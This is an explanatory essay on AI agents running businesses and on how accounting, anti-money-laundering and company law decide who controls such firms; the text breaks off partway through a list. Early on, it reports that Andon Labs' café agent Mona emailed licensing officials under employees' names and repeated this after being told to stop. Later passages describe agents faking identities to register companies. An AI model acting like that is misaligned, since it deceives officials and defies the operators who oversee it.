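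Sometimes nobody has control, as when two doctors from a Boston hospital tried to buy mugs at Andon Market in June while Luna, the AI agent that handled sales, was offline. The employee in the shop couldn't take cash or a card because nobody had authorized them to. The purchase then took about two weeks of emails and failed payment links, and the mugs arrived broken. Andon Labs could presumably have let the employee take the money, but it had left sales to Luna. A human deputy with a cash box would have fixed the problem at little cost, so the failure came as much from how the founders had divided authority as from the AI.

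A company's right to instruct an AI agent doesn't guarantee that the agent will obey. Mona, the AI agent managing Andon Labs's café, emailed Stockholm's alcohol licensing department in an employee's name, reasoning that officials would answer a person faster. The company told it to stop, but Mona did it again under a different employee's name, according to PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed*. The officials thought they were dealing with someone who could answer for the application, and the employees may not have known that their names were on it. Andon Labs could still have switched Mona off, but that would have left the café without a manager.

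Suppose Mona had promised the department that the café would close at ten, and the café then stayed open until midnight. The person whose name was on the email didn't make the promise, and Mona can't pay a fine. The authority would most likely pursue Andon Labs, which has the lease, the staff and the money. Andon Labs would then be the only one that could be held responsible for the café's daily decisions, although it had the least part in making them.

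### Companies advertised as having no employees

Companies have advertised AI bosses before. In 2022, the Chinese games company NetDragon appointed a virtual executive, Tang Yu, as rotating head of a subsidiary, and the drinks company Dictador gave a similar title to a robot called Mika. Human executives still made the major decisions at both companies, according to PYMNTS's *An AI Is About to Become a First-Time CEO*.

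Saying that a company has "no employees" is a different claim, and it can be literally true even when people do much of the work. Andon Labs employs everyone at Andon Market. If it moved the lease and the stock into a new company and kept the staff on its own payroll, the new company would have no employees, but nothing would change in the shop. Fortune (2026) reports that Petersson uses the more careful phrase zero human "decision-makers", but even that leaves out the people who told Luna to look at its handbook.

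The revenue such companies advertise needs the same care. An invented online shop might claim "$1.2m a year with no employees" because it sold $100,000 of goods in its best month and multiplied by twelve. Its actual figures for the year could be:

| | Amount |
|---|---|
| Sales over the past twelve months | $500,000 |
| Refunds | −$50,000 |
| Goods, advertising and AI services | −$200,000 |
| Freelancers and an outside packing firm | −$120,000 |
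| Profit before paying the founder | $130,000 |
| Cost of hiring someone to do the founder's work | −$120,000 |
| Profit after counting that work | $10,000 |

The payroll in this example is reported truthfully, because the freelancers and packers work for other businesses or for themselves, and the founder takes no salary. But the description leaves out $240,000 of human work, and the profit that seems to come from AI is mostly what the founder would have earned in a job.

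Publicity can also produce revenue that other firms couldn't copy. Andon Market has appeared on the front page of the New York Times, and Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, sees no clear purpose for the shop beyond marketing its creator. Some customers presumably came to see the AI. If AI-run boutiques became common, new ones would have to attract people who wanted their products, such as candles.

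The work of correcting an AI is easy to leave out of a business's reported labor because it falls to people who already have another job. Starbucks dropped an automated stock-counting tool that had made stores rearrange their storage and then left them short of products they needed, a shift supervisor told Fortune (2026). Andon Market's founders told Observer that they monitor every interaction (*Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store*, 2026). Businesses have a reason not to report this time as labor, since doing so would make them look less automated.

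### Will AI-run firms become common?

The cases so far are weak evidence for any forecast. Andon Labs took part in three of the four, the fourth has apparently not begun, and all the businesses are tiny. Andon Labs says it would step in over illegal or unethical decisions, but it also stepped in over lateness, so nobody knows how Luna's shop would turn out without intervention. The founders never expected the shop to make a profit. Many new boutiques lose money, and there is no identical shop with a human manager for comparison.

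Petersson expects companies to be run entirely by AI in future and thinks firms built around AI will undercut existing ones. Project Vend gives this some support, since its agent went from losing money to mostly making it within a year. Accounting Today's *An AI agent takes over a store and orders too many candles* reports that Luna's worst failures came from poor memory, which its creators expect to improve. In September, Andon Labs announced that it was opening its platform to others. If that makes managing agents easy to rent, owners can try one without building anything.

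For an owner, an agent is cheaper than a human manager if:

AI fees + cost of supervision + cost of extra mistakes < manager's pay

Suppose a manager costs $90,000 a year and an AI agent doing the same job costs $10,000. Supervising the agent for five hours a week at $80 an hour costs about $21,000 a year, so the owner still saves money unless the agent's extra mistakes cost more than $59,000. At 15 hours a week, supervision costs about $62,000, and the owner saves money only if the extra mistakes cost less than $18,000. Better models would reduce the cost of both supervision and mistakes. A firm that supervises hundreds of similar shops could also spread the work across them, since the same mistake will occur in many of them.

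Even so, management is a small part of what many businesses spend. If a café costs $600,000 a year to run and its manager earns $60,000, an agent that did the manager's job perfectly for free would cut costs by only 10%, because the baristas, rent and coffee would cost the same. That saving could be enough to win customers on a competitive street, but a good human manager might save as much by keeping staff longer. In a small software company, most of the costs may be salaries for the work that AI does best, which makes Skyfall's choice of target sensible.

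The law does little to stop an owner from signing whatever an AI agent puts forward. Somebody must be able to sign a lease, hold an alcohol license and appear in court. Andon Labs met its legal duties as tenant and employer, while the agents Luna and Mona managed the rest. The café passed a Swedish labor inspection, according to Fortune. Such requirements mostly prevent a firm from operating without a responsible person or company behind it, and a proposal in Delaware could change part of that.

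People's demand that a human be responsible could matter more. Andon Labs guarantees its workers' pay so that nobody's livelihood depends on an AI's judgment alone. An ordinary owner would have to pay for similar protection or find people willing to work without it. Owners may also be unwilling to accept liability for decisions they didn't make, and an insurer that covered them would probably require human checks. Checks that took 15 hours a week would eliminate most of the saving.

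These objections apply most to businesses with premises, staff and licenses. Many of them don't apply to a small online seller with no employees and little contact with regulators, so AI management will probably become common among such sellers first, with a human owner who remains legally responsible. The case for AI management is much less clear for larger employers, because one bad decision about staff or safety can cost more than a manager's salary.

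Skyfall's purchase, if it happens, would be a better test than another new shop, because the acquired company will have accounts from its years under human management. Revenue alone would be a poor measure of success. PYMNTS considers what would follow if the AI doubled revenue in six months, but an agent can do that by spending $2 on advertising for every extra $1 of sales. A fair comparison would use profit, minus the cost of everyone at Skyfall who worked on the business. It would also require a published record of each time one of them overruled the AI or told it what to look at.

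## How accounting and transparency rules decide who controls a company

Accountants, banks and company registries regularly have to decide who controls a company. Accountants need to know whose accounts should include the company's assets and debts. Banks and registries want the name of a human the police can ask about suspicious money. Courts sometimes hold the people who run a company to a director's duties even if they are not its official directors. Because these purposes differ, the same firm can have different controllers under different rules.

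Four parties have some claim to control an invented company that sells kitchenware online:

- The founder owns all the shares and is the only director, but hasn't looked at the business for two years and signs any form that arrives.
- The operator, a consultant with her own one-person company, writes the AI agent's instructions for $60,000 a year plus 10% of the profit.
- The supplier, a large AI company, provides the model for a usage fee.
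- The AI agent chooses the products, prices and wholesalers, and pays the bills.

### Control in a group's accounts

International Financial Reporting Standard 10 (IFRS 10) determines when one business must include another in its accounts. More than 140 jurisdictions use the international standards, and the Australian Accounting Standards Board's *AASB 10 Consolidated Financial Statements* (2011) reproduces this one. An investor controls a company only if it has all of these:

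- power, meaning existing rights that let it direct the activities that significantly affect the company's returns
- exposure to variable returns, such as dividends, which rise and fall with the company's performance
- the ability to use that power to change its own returns

The activities that matter for control can include buying and selling, developing products, raising money and appointing managers. At the kitchenware company, the AI agent does much of this, but the founder still has the power after two years of neglect, because rights count even if the holder has never used them. IFRS 10 covers only entities that prepare accounts, but if the founder owns the shares through a holding company, that company must include the kitchenware business in its accounts.

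A right has to be usable in practice. The standard lists barriers that can stop the holder from using it, including financial penalties, a lack of information and the absence of other managers able to do the job. Suppose the operator keeps the agent's instructions, the sales records and the wholesalers' contacts in her own account, and a replacement would need six months to rebuild them. The founder could dismiss her only by giving up half a year's sales, so an accountant might decide that the right to dismiss her isn't real. A founder who ignores a business can therefore still control it, but may not if it depends on someone irreplaceable.

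The operator makes important choices, and her share of the profit is a variable return. But IFRS 10 distinguishes people who decide for their own benefit from people who decide on someone else's behalf, whom it calls "agents" (not in the AI sense). If a single party can dismiss a decision-maker without giving a reason, and could do so in practice, she is that party's agent. So the operator doesn't control the company as long as the founder can replace her.

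A change of ownership could reverse this. Suppose the founder sells 35% of the shares to the operator and the rest to thousands of small investors. Out of every extra $100 of profit, the operator now receives a $10 fee and 35% of the remaining $90, or $41.50. The investors could vote her out, but thousands of them would have to act together. In a similar example in the standard, a manager with 35% of a fund's equity controls the fund, partly because that equity takes the first losses. A manager with a 2% stake does not control a fund. A manager with 20% may or may not, but control stays with the investors if an independent board reappoints the manager every year.

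IFRS 10 also covers companies that run on preset terms. One example is a company that only collects customers' debts and passes the money to investors. The only decision that affects its returns is what to do when a customer fails to pay, so whoever has the right to make that decision has power over the company, even before anyone defaults. This example resembles a firm whose software follows a fixed rule while a person handles the exceptions, but not the kitchenware company, where the AI agent makes new choices every day. Designing the business isn't enough for control either, so an operator who wrote the instructions once and left would not control the company.

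The AI agent can't be the controlling party, because the accounting standard defines a decision-maker as an entity. An accountant would instead look for whoever can instruct or replace the agent. If nobody can, the company may have no controlling party, since an investor whose power remains unclear after all the checks does not have control. The company's debts would then appear in its own accounts but not in any group's.

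### The natural person behind the company

Anti-money-laundering rules recognize only a human being as the person who ultimately controls a company. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body, sets the international standard. FATF's *Guidance on Beneficial Ownership for Legal Persons* (2023) explains that criminals use companies to hide who they are and where their money came from. It reports that only 9% of countries were effective at preventing this.

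*Beneficial Ownership of Bank Accounts & Exchange of Information* (Knobel, 2026) sets out the steps a bank follows under the FATF standard to identify a company's beneficial owner. The bank first looks for anyone with 25% of the shares. If it finds no one, or doubts that the shareholder is the real owner, it looks for anyone who has control by other means. If that also fails, it names a senior manager.

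For the kitchenware company, the bank would name the founder and probably look no further. If thousands of small investors owned the shares instead, the operator would be the obvious person with control by other means. If she then left and the AI agent carried on alone, the bank would have to name a senior manager, but the company wouldn't have one. The bank would presumably write down whichever director signs the forms. The police would then have a name, but that director might know nothing about the business.

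British rules cover more people. A company must report everyone who holds more than 25% of its shares or votes, can appoint or remove most of its board, or has "significant influence or control" in some other way. Government guidance describes control as the power to direct a company's policies and activities, and significant influence as the ability to ensure that the company generally does what the person wants. The operator might therefore appear on the register alongside the founder. The guidance normally exempts suppliers and professional advisers, including management consultants, unless their role goes well beyond the usual one. An operator who writes all the standing instructions for a business whose director never reads them arguably has such a role.

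The Companies Act 2006 also recognizes shadow directors, people on whose directions or instructions a company's directors are "accustomed to act". Shadow directors owe duties to the company much as appointed directors do. Giving professional advice doesn't by itself make someone a shadow director, but the Court of Appeal held in *Secretary of State for Trade and Industry v Deverell* that advice can count as direction, and that someone can be a shadow director even if the board keeps some judgment of its own. If the founder routinely signs what the operator sends, the operator is probably a shadow director.

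Suppose the founder signs whatever the AI agent sends. The agent would fit the description of a shadow director better than anyone else, but the law requires a shadow director to be a person. A company can qualify, so a court could consider the agent's supplier. However, the supplier gives no directions about this particular business, and its model is following the operator's instructions.

### What the United States still requires

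Under the Corporate Transparency Act, most small companies were due to report their owners to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), part of the US Treasury. According to the law firm Dorsey (2022), the rules counted as an owner "any individual" who exercised substantial control over the company or owned at least 25% of it. In March 2025, FinCEN exempted American companies. In August 2026, it made the exemption permanent and said it would delete the information that Americans had already reported, according to the U.S. Department of the Treasury's *FinCEN Permanently Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements* (2026). Foreign companies registered to do business in the United States must still report, but only about foreign individuals.

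An American kitchenware company therefore reports nobody to FinCEN, whoever or whatever runs it. The exemption covers 99.9% of businesses, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Ellison sues to block Trump Administration’s gift to fraudsters* (2026). Minnesota, 19 other states and the District of Columbia sued in October 2026 to overturn the exemption and stop the deletion. If they win, American companies could have to report again, but the exemption stands for now, according to Sidley's *State Attorneys General Sue to Challenge FinCEN’s Beneficial Ownership Reporting Rule*. New York has its own law for limited liability companies, but it is narrower than first intended, according to Pillsbury (2026).

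The Code of Federal Regulations' *Beneficial ownership requirements for legal entity customers* still requires a bank to identify each individual who owns at least 25% of a company, and one individual with significant responsibility for managing it. The manager can be an executive or anyone who "regularly performs similar functions". At the kitchenware company, the operator comes closer to doing that job than the founder, who has the title. The bank can accept whichever name the company gives, unless it knows of a reason to doubt it.

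Since February 2026, banks have had to identify a company's owners only when it opens its first account, when new facts cast doubt on the earlier information, or when the bank's own risk procedures require it, according to Orrick's *FinCEN grants ‘exceptive relief’ from certain customer due diligence requirements* (2026). In November, FinCEN proposed writing this into the rule. WilmerHale's *FinCEN Proposes Revisions to Beneficial Owner Information Collection* (2026) supports the change because asking a customer for the same information again has little value. That is true of most companies, but a founder could hand the whole business to an AI agent a year after opening the account, and the bank might have no reason to ask again, since the shares would still belong to the same person.

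### Where the tests disagree

The table applies each test to the original kitchenware company, with the founder as sole shareholder.

| Test | Founder | Operator | Supplier | AI agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFRS 10 | Yes, through a holding company | No, because the founder can dismiss her | No | No, not an entity |
| FATF's steps | Yes, as owner | Only if the bank doubts the founder's role | No | No, not a natural person |
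| UK register | Yes, as owner | Possibly, through significant influence | Normally exempt | No, not a person |
| UK shadow director | No, already an appointed director | Probably | Unlikely | No, not a person |
| US bank rule | Yes, as owner | Possibly, as the manager | No | No, not an individual |
| FinCEN register | No report | No report | No report | No report |

Nearly every test that identifies anyone identifies the founder, who makes no decisions. This result is still reasonable, because the founder can dismiss the operator and sell or close the company, and has the right to its profits. A fraud investigator would want to start with the founder. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, these tests mostly find formal authority, and the shadow director rule comes closest to testing for real authority.

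The tests differ most on the operator. She has no right to keep her position, so an accountant would not count her as controlling the company, but a British court might hold her to the duties of a director. Both can be right, because a group's accounts should show who could take over the company's assets, while liability should fall on someone who was giving the orders.

The AI agent gets a "no" in every row for the same reason, and none of the rules requires anyone to record that it manages the company. A registry would have to add a question to find out how many companies AI agents run.

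### Knobel's four cases

Andres Knobel, the lead beneficial ownership researcher at the Tax Justice Network, a campaign group, has considered what happens as people withdraw further from a company. The Tax Justice Network's *When AI runs a company, who is the beneficial owner* (2025) describes four cases:

| Who registers the company | Who controls it | What AI does | Closest existing problem |
|---|---|---|---|
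| A person | A person | Fakes an identity for the register | Nominees, who lend their names to hidden owners |
| AI | A person | Chooses names and countries and files the forms | Shelf companies, which people set up in bulk to sell |
| A person | AI | Makes the decisions | None |
| AI | AI | Everything | Circular ownership, in part |

Knobel thinks AI makes old problems easier to cause when a person keeps control, and he puts simple automation in the same category. If software buys gold below one price and sells above another, the person who chose the prices is still in charge, like someone who sets up a trust and writes its terms. His concern is AI that acts with "substantial autonomy" in ways that even its developers can't predict or control. He argues that a founder with no technical background who merely pays for such a system can't reasonably count as controlling the company.

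Unpredictability seems a weak reason on its own. Owners can't fully predict a human manager either, and accountants still treat an owner who can dismiss the manager as in control. Knobel also accepts that the law could name the founder as owner. The law would already do so under FATF's steps, so a company that a person sets up and leaves to AI has a beneficial owner on paper.

It is harder to tell who controls a company that AI both registers and runs. Knobel imagines someone asking an openly available model to make money, and the model then setting up companies that the person doesn't own and may not know about. In ACAMS Today's *AI, human accountability and company ownership* (2025), he gives the example of an AI agent asked to design the most appealing shoe. The agent decides to test the shoes' appeal by selling them, and it needs a company to do that.

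An AI agent would have to lie or find a helper to register a company. Britain's registration form, for example, requires the name and address of each initial shareholder, and an AI agent has neither. But EU countries must let people form at least private limited companies online, and in Estonia it can take less than two hours. An agent could submit a fake passport image or pay someone to register on its behalf. Britain has made this harder since November 2025 by requiring new directors and beneficial owners to verify their identity.

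Knobel compares such companies to circular ownership. John sets up Company A, which sets up and owns Company B. He then transfers his shares in A to B, so each company owns the other and no human appears in the ownership chain. John still runs the bank accounts and signs the contracts, so an investigator who looks for control will find him.

Circular ownership can also hide someone who keeps a small stake. Suppose John keeps 10% of A, B owns the other 90%, and A owns B. John's stake is below the 25% threshold. But of every $100 A pays out, $90 goes to B and can return to A to be paid out again, so John can eventually collect the full $100. British law generally bars a subsidiary from owning shares in its parent, though Knobel says such structures have been easy to create for years.

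The comparison shows that companies without a human owner are not new. But an AI agent could make it harder to tell who controls such a company. The investigator finds John only by looking for whoever signs the contracts, and if an AI agent signs them, that search leads only to the agent. Some legal forms have no members, so an agent might not even need the circle.

### Counting whoever benefits

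Knobel proposes counting anyone who benefits from a company, especially financially, as a beneficial owner. Colombia already counts the right to receive dividends. He expects people to keep using AI for their own gain, so tracing the money should lead to a person. Registries would need to collect details of the company's bank accounts, assets and payments, as well as a passport. He also suggests that the people who benefit could be liable for harm the company causes.

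The proposal has a precedent in the rules for trusts, where one person manages property for another. According to Knobel, banks must identify everyone involved in a trust, including the beneficiaries, even if they control nothing. A company that AI runs for a passive human resembles a trust, and the proposal would treat it like one. By contrast, under an American banking rule in the Code of Federal Regulations (2016), being entitled to the money in an account does not by itself make someone, such as a child, the account's beneficial owner.

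A company's beneficial owners are harder to identify when it reinvests its profits. Suppose an AI-controlled company sells $2m of goods in a year. It pays $1.2m to wholesalers and $0.3m to its model supplier, and spends the remaining $0.5m on more stock. If the company has shareholders, a test based on the right to dividends still identifies them, but a test based on payments received does not. If it has no shareholders, both tests fail. Only its suppliers have gained anything, and a rule that counted every benefit would list the wholesalers as its beneficial owners.

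Under IFRS 10, a manager counts as acting on someone else's behalf only if they receive no more than the going rate for the work. A benefit test could likewise ignore normal payments and look for excessive ones. If the company paid a consultant $200,000 for work worth $50,000, the extra $150,000 would be a good reason to investigate. But the test would still identify nobody if the company paid fair prices and kept the rest of its money.

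Spreading the profits over many people causes different problems. Suppose 10,000 people hold digital tokens that entitle them to equal shares of a $1m annual profit, or $100 each. With a 25% threshold, the register would list none of them, and without one it would list 10,000 people who have no influence. If the company caused $5m of damage, an equal split would cost each holder $500, or five years of income from the tokens. Making each holder liable for the full amount would ruin whoever was easiest to find. One person could also hold 3,000 of the tokens under different names and receive 30% of the profit without the register showing it.

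Large listed companies also have thousands of small shareholders, and regulators accept this because the companies have directors. For a token-funded firm, asking who can change the AI agent's instructions would make more sense than asking who receives $100. The benefit test works best when one person quietly collects the money from a company that seems to run itself, which is probably the case Knobel has most in mind. The test usefully supplements the ownership and control tests but could not replace them.

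In his ACAMS Today article, Knobel goes further and proposes that every company have at least one human who is liable for it. When the company is formed, and whenever its ownership changes, officials or licensed professionals would check that this person exists. He would suspend online registration until there is a reliable way to detect fakes. Requiring a liable person would deal with both reinvestment and tokens, since that person need not receive anything.

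But the person might have only $2,000 in savings and be lending their name for a small fee. The threat of prison might deter them from helping a criminal, but they couldn't pay for $5m of damage, so the rule would work better with compulsory insurance. The checks would also miss a founder who registers in person and hands control of the company to an AI agent the following week, because the ownership wouldn't change. An annual declaration of who can instruct and stop the agent would cover that case and be cheaper than ending online registration.

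### When many firms use one supplier's model

The firm that supplies the kitchenware company's AI model may also supply thousands of other businesses. Under IFRS 10, a company's dependence on a supplier's critical technology is a sign that the supplier might have power over it, but the supplier has that power only if it also has rights over the company's decisions.

A franchisor sets rules to protect its brand, but the franchisee runs the business on its own account and decides how to fund it, so the franchisor usually doesn't control it. An AI supplier's list of forbidden uses is similar to those rules. The supplier's ability to cut off a customer is more like a lender's right to seize a borrower's assets, because it may let the supplier close the business but doesn't let it run the business.

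A supplier starts to look like a controller when it can steer the company's business toward itself. The standard gives particular weight to evidence that an outsider can get a company to make significant deals for the outsider's benefit, even without a contractual right. Suppose the supplier also owns a wholesale marketplace and trains its model to prefer that marketplace, and the kitchenware company's agent moves $800,000 of its $1m in annual purchases there. If the agent buys elsewhere when the operator tells it to, the supplier has influence, like a search engine that lists its own products first. If the agent keeps buying there regardless of its instructions, and switching models is impractical, the supplier is directing part of the business.

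Requiring a company to disclose what it pays its AI supplier is a milder option than declaring the supplier its parent company. IAS 24, the international standard on related parties, already requires a company to disclose what it pays another firm for providing its key managers. The standard was written for people, and an AI agent probably doesn't count as a key manager. Extending the standard to AI managers would show investors which companies depend on the same supplier without implying that the supplier controls them.

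Customers who use the same model are exposed to the same mistakes, even if its supplier does not steer them. Suppose 1,000 shops each have a 1% chance per year of a ruinous pricing error. If their managers err independently, about 10 shops fail each year, and almost never more than 25. If all the shops use one model and it makes the same error everywhere, there is a 99% chance each year that none fail and a 1% chance that all 1,000 do. The average is 10 failures a year in both cases, but a bank that had lent to all the shops would much prefer the independent managers. This risk exists even if the supplier does not control any of the shops or know that they exist.

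Economists have had a similar argument about index funds, which own shares in most large companies, including rivals. Suppose one airline could gain $10m by cutting its fares, but a competitor would lose $15m. An investor who owns shares only in the first airline would want the cut. A fund that owns 7% of each would lose $350,000 from it. Azar, Schmalz and Tecu (2018), in *Anticompetitive Effects of Common Ownership*, estimated that shared ownership had raised American air fares by 3–7%. Dennis, Gerardi and Schenone (2022) re-examined the evidence and concluded that the link between shared ownership and fares came from the airlines' market shares, which are part of the measure of shared ownership, and not from who owned the airlines.

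Funds have votes and a share of the profits, but they rarely influence a particular fare. A model supplier has no votes, but its product may set every price. Whether the supplier also has the fund's motive depends on how it charges. A supplier that charges a flat fee gains nothing if two rival customers stop competing. One that took 1% of both airlines' profits would lose $50,000 from the fare cut, so it would have a small reason to train its model against such cuts.

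Competition could suffer even if nobody intends to weaken it. In the German gas station study, margins rose when both local rivals adopted pricing software, and nobody had to own or direct both stations. Competition authorities therefore shouldn't wait for proof that a supplier controls its customers. They would learn more from the share of each market that uses the same model to set prices, which no ownership register records.

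### Identifiers for agents

Several proposals would attach a responsible person to the AI agent, whoever owns the company. Chan and colleagues (*IDs for AI Systems*, 2024) suggest giving each running copy of an AI system an identifier, like an aircraft's registration number. Anyone dealing with it could look up information such as whom to contact if it malfunctions. South and colleagues (*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, 2025) propose digital credentials that show who authorized an agent and what it may do. They would build these on the systems that already let people log in to one website with an account from another.

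Such credentials would have helped in Stockholm, where Andon Labs' AI café manager, Mona, emailed the licensing department under employees' names. If officials had required a credential with each application, they would have seen that the sender was software acting for Andon Labs, and they could have checked whether the software had permission to apply for an alcohol license.

Financial regulators in Europe have required investment firms since 2018 to state in their transaction reports which person or algorithm made each investment decision. Over two million companies and funds have a Legal Entity Identifier, a 20-character code that regulators introduced after the 2008 financial crisis. The identifier's records include a company's parent, as determined by accounting rules such as IFRS 10. An AI agent's credential could include the code of the company it works for, so that a wholesaler could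 trace an order from the agent to the company and then to its parent.

A useful entry would also name the person who can change the agent's instructions, the person who can stop it, and the model it uses. For the kitchenware company, these would be the operator, the founder and the supplier's model. No existing test records this much. It would make sense to register each deployment once instead of every copy, because an agent may start hundreds of short-lived copies of itself in a day.

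Honest firms would register their agents, but a criminal running an openly available model on a private server would not. The requirement would therefore have to apply to those the agent deals with. If banks, registries and large marketplaces refused to deal with unidentified agents, an unregistered one would struggle to hold money or form a company. It could still pretend to be a person, so this works only if identity checks on people are also good. In *Humans at the Helm*, a blog post for the consulting firm PwC, Benedict (2025) also proposes a switch that lets regulators stop an autonomous organization that threatens financial markets. That would be easier to enforce against agents on a licensed trading platform than against those on private servers.

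An agent's identifier is only as informative as the company records it leads to. ACAMS Today reports that few of the more than 140 jurisdictions in the Tax Justice Network's index have public registers of beneficial owners. A wholesaler could trace an order to an American company and find that the federal government has no record of the company's owners.

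## Legal forms for companies managed by AI

### A company with no members

An AI agent can't own shares or serve as a company director, but parts of the United States may already allow one to run a company that has no human owner. Shawn Bayern, a law professor at Florida State University, made this argument in *Of Bitcoins, Independently Wealthy Software, and the Zero-Member LLC* (2014). His argument relies on the limited liability company (LLC), which protects its owners, or "members", from its debts. The members can choose almost any management arrangement in a private contract called the operating agreement.

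Bayern's method works like this:

1. A person forms an LLC and becomes its only member.
2. The person adopts an operating agreement that commits the LLC to do whatever a particular piece of software decides.
3. The agreement also provides that the LLC will continue if it has no members.
4. The person leaves.

The company can still own property, sign contracts and sue. The software has no legal rights of its own, but it decides how the company uses its rights.

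The third step is the doubtful one, because roughly twenty states base their LLC laws on a uniform act that dissolves a company after 90 consecutive days without members. The act lists the rules that an operating agreement may not change, and Bayern points out that the 90-day rule isn't on the list. If a court still applied the rule, his fallback would be the circular ownership described in the previous section, in which two LLCs own each other, so each always has a member.

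The lawyer Matthew Scherer rejects this reading in *Of Wild Beasts and Digital Analogues* (2018). He doubts that courts would use a gap in the LLC statutes to give software a legal personality that legislators never discussed. The uniform act gives him some support, because it defines an operating agreement as an agreement of the members, and it is unclear how an agreement among nobody could bind a company. Delaware's ordinary LLC law is less favorable to Bayern than the uniform act, because it dissolves a company that loses its last member unless a successor takes that member's place.

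No court appears to have ruled on the question. Bayern probably has the better reading of the uniform act's list, but Scherer may better predict what judges would do. Such a company would most likely end up in court because it had harmed someone, and the judge would have little sympathy for its founder's drafting. By then the company might have operated for years, since registries don't check whether an LLC still has members.

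Other scholars have taken up Bayern's argument. In a 2023 essay in Science, Nay and co-authors found no clear obstacle in several states' laws to a company that an AI agent runs alone. Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez (2026) cite the essay in *Delaware Secretary of State partners with Norm Ai to propose the AIC*.

### LoPucki's warning

Lynn LoPucki, another American law professor, accepted that such companies were possible but thought them dangerous. *Algorithmic Entities* (2018) predicted that they would do best in crime and terrorism, where they have the greatest advantage over companies that people control. The police can't jail a program as they can the head of a gang. A company also gives the program a name under which it can trade and build up money while customers assume a person is in charge.

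LoPucki argued that governments would struggle to stop software from controlling companies, for four reasons. Software can control most types of company in most countries. A company can switch to another jurisdiction's law with some paperwork. Governments, especially in the United States, often don't know who controls the companies they register. And because jurisdictions compete for registrations, one that tightened its rules would mainly drive companies elsewhere.

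The third reason has become stronger since the US Treasury exempted American companies from reporting their owners. The prediction about crime is less convincing. A criminal program needs a bank or cryptocurrency exchange, a server and usually a model, and any of those suppliers can cut it off. A human criminal who uses an agent gets most of the same advantages and keeps the money. The first "ownerless" criminal companies will therefore probably have hidden owners.

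### Laws for firms governed by blockchain software

Several states have passed laws for firms governed partly by software. In a decentralized autonomous organization (DAO), holders of digital tokens vote on proposals. Programs count the votes and pay out the money. These programs run on a blockchain, a shared ledger that no single participant can rewrite.

Members of DAOs wanted a legal form because a group that does business without one may count as a general partnership, which makes every partner liable for all its debts. In 2024, a federal judge in California let a lawsuit proceed against large investors in Lido, a cryptocurrency DAO, on the theory that they were its partners.

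Vermont created a blockchain-based LLC in 2018. Wyoming passed a law for decentralized autonomous organizations (DAOs) in 2021, followed by Tennessee in 2022 and Utah in 2023. Wyoming's original act let founders choose "algorithmic" management, but only if someone could update the underlying programs. It also required a DAO to dissolve if it approved no proposals and took no action for a year. In 2024, Wyoming added a nonprofit form that requires at least 100 members.

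These laws fit AI agents badly. A typical DAO program might pay a contractor if holders of 60% of the tokens vote yes, and any member who can read code can check that rule beforehand. An AI agent would choose the contractor itself. Quinn (2026) makes a similar distinction in *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test*, noting that Delaware would specifically allow AI agents to be company managers.

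### Delaware's Artificial Intelligence Company

The Delaware proposal began with a resolution of the state legislature. The state's AI commission then set up a subcommittee under Patrick Callahan to design a trial of AI agents in corporate governance (Delaware Artificial Intelligence Commission, 2025). This led to a draft bill dated June 2, 2026, *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (Delaware General Assembly, 2026). The bill would create a legal form called the artificial intelligence company (AIC). For now, it would allow AICs only inside a "regulatory sandbox", a supervised trial in which officials can waive some rules.

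| Feature | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|
| Manager | An AI agent that pursues preset goals "without routine human supervision or intervention" |
| Owner | Exactly one member: an individual, or a Delaware corporation, limited partnership, statutory trust or LLC |
| Human contact | An individual who acts for the member |
| Capital | Assets greater than all liabilities plus a minimum that the secretary of state sets, and cash of at least that minimum |
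| Records | A signed record of every action by the agent or the member |
| Stopping the agent | A sworn statement that the applicant is able to terminate it |
| Length of trial | Up to 24 months for each company, within a 30-month program |

The draft blocks Bayern's method because an AIC dissolves when it has no member, and its operating agreement can't change that. If the AIC loses its agent, the member has to run the business until it appoints another, which it must do within 30 days.

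The rule on records could be useful because it covers the member as well as the agent. Under the draft, Andon Labs would arguably have had to record how it prompted its shop's AI manager before the dismissal. The sworn statement about terminating the agent is weaker because nobody has to test the off switch before the company starts trading.

A committee with ten voting members would choose the companies. Applicants would list the Delaware laws they wanted the committee to waive, and the agency that enforces a law could refuse the waiver. Applicants could not ask for relief from criminal or consumer protection law, and nobody could appeal the committee's decisions in court. Before dealing with anyone, an AIC would have to disclose its member's name, the member's protection from liability and where to complain. It would also have to explain that the trial is temporary and that Delaware does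 not endorse the product.

Two definitions make the trial narrower than most descriptions suggest. Only an "entity" can take part, and the draft's definition of that word excludes individuals, so a person could be a member of an AIC only if the form continued after the trial. The same word limits whom an AIC can deal with. Read literally, the draft would allow an AIC to sell coffee to a restaurant company but not to an individual customer. The drafters may not have intended this, because they also tell trading partners where to take consumer complaints.

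### What an AI manager knows and intends

Many legal claims depend on what the defendant knew or intended, which is hard to establish for software. Suppose an AIC sells a delivery van to a bakery and tells the bakery that the van has never been in an accident. The model's training data included a public report of an accident involving the van, but the agent never mentioned it in its notes. If the bakery sues for fraud, the two sides could spend years arguing about whether a model "knows" everything in its training data.

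Under the draft, a court would presume that both the agent and the company know any fact that the agent holds or can derive from its "structure, abilities, and training". The bakery wouldn't have to show that the agent had the report in mind.

A court would also presume that the agent intended each act it took or told someone else to take, along with any consequence that an ordinarily prudent person would have foreseen. If the agent sold the van despite its faulty brakes, the court would presume that the agent intended a foreseeable crash.

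The standard for knowledge is much more demanding than the standard for intent. A model trained on much of the public web might be able to derive nearly any published fact, including many that no human salesperson would know. But the agent is presumed to intend only what a sensible person would foresee. If a model could work out that two safe cleaning products become toxic in an unusual mixture, a court might presume that it knew of the danger but not that it meant to poison anyone.

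Courts usually let a defendant rebut a presumption with evidence, so neither of these presumptions has to be conclusive. The draft doesn't specify what evidence would be enough. An agent's records might show that it searched for accidents and found none, but the records might also be incomplete or invented.

The presumption of knowledge covers both the agent and the AIC, but the presumption of intent covers only the agent. Because the agent acts for the AIC, a court might well attribute the agent's intent to the AIC. The presumptions would make it easier to win a case against the AIC, but they don't establish what its owner knew.

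### When the owner has to pay

The AIC's debts are normally its own. Under the Delaware General Assembly draft, the member can still become liable in several ways:

- The AIC had too little capital when it did the harm, and ordinary legal rules would treat it as the member's agent or instrument.
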